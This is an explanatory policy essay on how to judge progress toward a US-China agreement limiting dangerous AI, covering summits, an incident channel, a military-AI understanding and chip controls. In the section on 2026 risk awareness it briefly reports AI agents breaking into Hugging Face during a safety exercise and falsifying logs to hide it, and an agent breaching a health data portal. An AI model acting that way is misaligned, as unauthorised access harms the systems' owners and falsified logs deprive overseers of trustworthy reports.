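Between 2023 and the end of 2026, governments held four large AI summits, opened a treaty for signature and created a UN scientific panel. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. People who want an agreement to limit dangerous AI can call these steps steady progress, and those who think one is impossible can reply that neither country has given anything up. They could go on disagreeing indefinitely unless they say in advance what would count as progress.

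A planner who has worked backwards is well placed to check progress against the diplomatic record, because the plan already lists the steps that have to come before a treaty is signed. For each step, they write down an event that outsiders could observe and a date by which it has to happen. If the date passes without the event, they know which step needs attention. Meetings are poor signs of progress, since governments with no intention of limiting AI hold them too. The most useful sign is something a government would be unlikely to do unless it was moving towards limits.

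### Seven signs

The signs below run roughly from the cheapest for a government to the most expensive.

| Sign | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement of risk | Both governments endorse the same text naming a catastrophic danger from AI | Separate speeches on safety |
| Working channel | Named offices on each side exchange test messages | An announcement that a channel will exist |
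| Incident notification | One government tells the other about a real incident before the press does | A comment on something already in the news |
| Agreed definitions | One written text defines an "incident" or a "large training run" for both | Each country's own wording |
| Joint technical work on verification | Engineers from both countries measure the same training run and compare results | A seminar about verification |
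| Negotiating mandate | Both leaders tell named officials to negotiate limits | A dialogue to "exchange views" |
| Binding limits | A text in force stops developers in both countries from doing something they would otherwise do | A ban on something nobody can do yet |

Governments don't always go through these steps in order. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, but they didn't hold their joint measurement experiment until 1988. A missing early sign is therefore a warning rather than proof of failure. A missing mandate is more serious, because officials can't agree to limits that nobody has authorised them to discuss.

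The mandate also has the tightest deadline. If the planner still wants a signature in June 2029, the process should have started in June 2025, going by Oliver Guest's middle estimate of four years from awareness to signature. If preparation halves that time, the process can start as late as June 2027. A planner who sees no mandate by then should choose a later date for signature, if the danger allows one, or put more work into a faster emergency deal between leaders.

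### The events and what they bind

| Date | Who agreed | What they agreed | Does it bind? | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | No | Shared statement of risk |
| May 2024, Seoul | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | No | A start on definitions |
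| September 2024, Council of Europe convention | The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and others, but not China | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it | None |
| November 2024, Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | Shared statement on one danger |
| February 2025, Paris | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | No | None |
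| August 2025, United Nations | The General Assembly | To create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | It creates them but doesn't restrict anyone's AI | None yet |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | To spread the benefits of AI | No | None |
| September 2026, Washington | Donald Trump and Xi | To set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue | No | Channel announced |
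| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi, by the American account | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | No, and it is unwritten | Possibly a shared statement on one danger |

The Council of Europe's text is the only legally binding one in the table. It mainly covers how public authorities use AI and doesn't limit training. It leaves each state some choice about how to deal with private companies and exempts national security.

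### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit series was closer to the goal when it started than it is now. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the Bletchley meeting was unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The meeting set up a panel of experts to write an international report on AI safety and gave companies a place to present their safety plans, which more companies did in Seoul.

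France renamed the Paris event an "action" summit and put investment first. The organisers left company safety plans and new security threats off the main programme, so other groups held hurried sessions on them in hotels around the city. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the final statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign. The British government also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

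The summits reached one of the listed signs, a shared statement of risk, at the first meeting and later moved away from it. RUSI's commentary advised against steering the New Delhi summit back to Bletchley's subjects, because one meeting covering extreme risk, growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all three. It recommended a separate process for the security of the most advanced models, which would require less from an American government that dislikes broad regulation. The US-Chinese talks of 2026 are closer to that proposal than anything the summits produced.

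Unlike a small club, the UN lets all its members take part, but its panel of 40 scientists may only summarise evidence. It may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still help with definitions if both powers came to accept its descriptions of risk.

Governance of military AI has some support elsewhere. In World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*, a November 2026 report, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers endorse stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, but their statement sets no limits on anyone. The Netherlands is a more important partner than its size suggests because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need.

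### What 1,041 policy documents have in common

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, gives a more hopeful picture of the work outside Washington and Beijing. It reports on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the G20, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The researchers found that these bodies agreed on what AI governance should achieve, although there was reason to expect them to split between American and Chinese approaches. The shared goals include accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses in health and climate policy.

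The bodies disagree about how to make AI decisions open to challenge. APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials who approve a system before anyone uses it. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on common principles. Turbov calls such methods functionally equivalent. On this view, governments can cooperate without identical rules, and the agreement should outlast changes of government because it came from shared problems rather than negotiation.

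Some of the similarity between these documents may have come from copying. The G20 and the OECD have many members in common, and Turbov notes that the OECD's non-binding principles of 2019 had become the baseline for the G20 by 2024. Bodies that borrow from one another will produce similar documents even if their members do little to carry them out.

A bigger difficulty for anyone planning a limit on training is that every government could pursue all the shared priorities and still let its companies build superintelligence. Equivalent methods also work only where a weak rule mostly hurts the country that has it. If ASEAN's notices to citizens turn out to be useless, people in South-East Asia suffer, not people in Africa. But if one country caps training at 10^24 FLOP and another at 10^26, the second allows runs a hundred times larger, and the results affect everyone.

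The idea is more useful for steps further down the list. Two governments could collect AI incident reports from their companies in quite different ways and still send each other the same warning.

### The incident channel

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites former American officials who argue that such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That is a good reason to talk, but it applies equally to a government that intends to keep racing.

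The new talks began in September, when the US and China held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. The arrangement gives AI a regular place in meetings between powerful officials. But those officials also negotiate tariffs, so the AI talks could stall whenever trade talks do.

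Trump and Xi confirmed the result at their Washington summit a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, lists a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House described much the same arrangements but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

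A fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. VOA collected suggestions from specialists:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would trigger a notice when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) gets into websites in either country without permission.
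- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks an incident that touched nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Officials might exchange notices every month under Triolo's definition but go years without one under Chan's. The broader definition is better for building trust, because officials who use a channel only in an emergency get little practice in judging each other's evidence.

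Triolo adds that each government needs a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report incidents, because it can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. The planner can work on this condition now. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He also thinks the channel will last only if each side protects the sensitive information it receives. By these standards, the second sign, a working channel, had not yet appeared, and the announcement didn't identify the offices at each end.

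### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue, "in November" according to Xinhua and "by November" according to the White House. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, says the two sides had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter and then set the date for 27 November. It also says Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations had begun. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese business publication, still described the meeting as due that month.

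It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. Trump and Xi had talked about AI in Shenzhen eight days earlier, so someone could argue that they had already kept the promise. A planner who had written down "officials meet under the dialogue and publish an agreed record by 30 November" would not accept that argument. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but without a record, it would be hard to tell whether the talks had covered anything beyond the dates of the next ones.

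Caixin's article, by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the talks cover what developers should have to do before they release a system. Bessent had taken a step toward this by saying he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. If the two governments then required such tests, each could keep its own law, and neither would have to admit foreign inspectors. Required tests would do much less than a limit on training, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it, but they would put a duty on developers in both countries for the first time.

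### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks.

Trump and Xi were able to put a shared position in writing that day. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On AI, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific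 limits on military systems.

Bessent's own wording also varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers to both "any military decisions" and a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a ship's automatic missile defence, which has seconds to react. The second might allow software to choose every target once a general had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

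This understanding covers more than the one of November 2024 but commits the two governments to less. Biden and Xi's understanding dealt only with the use of nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their published accounts. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agrees with the aim, told VOA that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Officials in the dialogue could sensibly develop such scenarios and use them to check whether they mean the same thing by "human involvement."

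### Was 2026 a risk awareness moment?

AI company leaders probably had their risk awareness moment, in Guest's sense, in 2026. VOA recounts reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

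In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also held back some of his company's work. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", made the call more public. One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, and another put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. Company heads briefed the UN Security Council.

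Holding back in the middle of a race risks losing ground to rivals, so it is better evidence of alarm than a speech. The alarm also spread to people who had favoured competition. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. In 2025 he had helped write the proposal for rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage.

The evidence is weaker among politicians. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but one member is far from a majority. Trump rejects "globalist regulation" but has also said that "we have to be careful". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he says both he and Xi want regulations. These remarks are compatible if he means rules that each country makes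 for itself.

His main domestic step fits that reading. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a penalty. But the accord shows that the president thinks AI companies need some checking, which makes him easier to approach than someone who sees no danger.

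Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. China has also proposed restricting exports of Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking. Both suggest concern about security, but they don't show whether China's leaders worry about losing control of superintelligence or mostly about spies and criminals.

So the leading companies and some politicians had such a moment in 2026, but the president didn't. That matters because Guest thought his proposed agreement would almost certainly need such a moment among the policy elite of at least one of the two countries. The slowdown also showed the limits of companies acting alone. When Amodei announced his company's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An executive who believes that will slow down by months at most unless someone can assure him that his competitors are slowing down too.

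### Chips and the other direction of travel

A list of hopeful signs can leave out conditions that are getting worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had just told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

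The controls reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, but they also gave Chinese developers more reason to use domestic chips. Alibaba said it was training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. A register that starts from Nvidia's sales records would miss those chips. If China gets most of its AI chips from its own factories by 2029, inspectors will need access to those factories, which is much more to ask than access to a few data centres. Alongside the seven signs, the planner should track how many Chinese chips outsiders can account for, because that number could fall every year even while the diplomacy appears to go well.

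### Early steps or a substitute

Those who see the talks as early steps can point out that in two years the two governments went from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a dialogue, a planned incident channel and a broader discussion of military AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on at present, but he thinks talks can help each of them understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could become a foundation. If they are right, it would be a mistake to judge the talks by whether they produced limits, because nobody could have obtained any in 2026.

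A sceptic would say the talks make an AI race safer to run. A hotline is useful because it reduces the danger that one side mistakes an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it also removes one of the reasons to stop racing. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A government could hold a dialogue twice a year and report each one as a success without ever discussing limits on AI.

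The Cold War gives some support to both. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban in 1963, but didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972. That nine-year gap is little comfort to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

A joint test of verification would help us choose between the two readings much more than another summit or the first message through the incident channel. Governments have little reason to let each other's engineers measure a training run unless they are considering an agreement that depends on such measurements. Another summit is likely under either reading. A first message through the incident channel would be welcome, but it would also fit both readings, since two rivals with no interest in limits would still want to avoid an accidental war.

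Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose the planner thinks the talks are equally likely to be early steps or a substitute. The chance of another round within a year is 95 per cent if they are early steps and 85 per cent if they are a substitute. For an announced joint test, the chances are 40 per cent and 4 per cent.

| What happens within a year | Chance that the talks are early steps |
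|---|---|
| Another round of talks | 53% |
| The governments announce a joint test | 91% |
| They announce no joint test | 38% |

A year without a joint test is disappointing but not decisive, because even governments heading for limits would often take longer. If a second year passed without one, with the same chances as in the first, the figure would fall to 28 per cent. Researchers in both countries can propose a test now, using a small model with no secrets in it, and ask for it to be on the agenda of the next dialogue. If both governments accept, the planner will have the most informative sign on the list after a mandate. If one refuses, the planner will learn from its reasons whether the obstacle is secrecy, which engineers may be able to reduce, or unwillingness to consider a limit at all.
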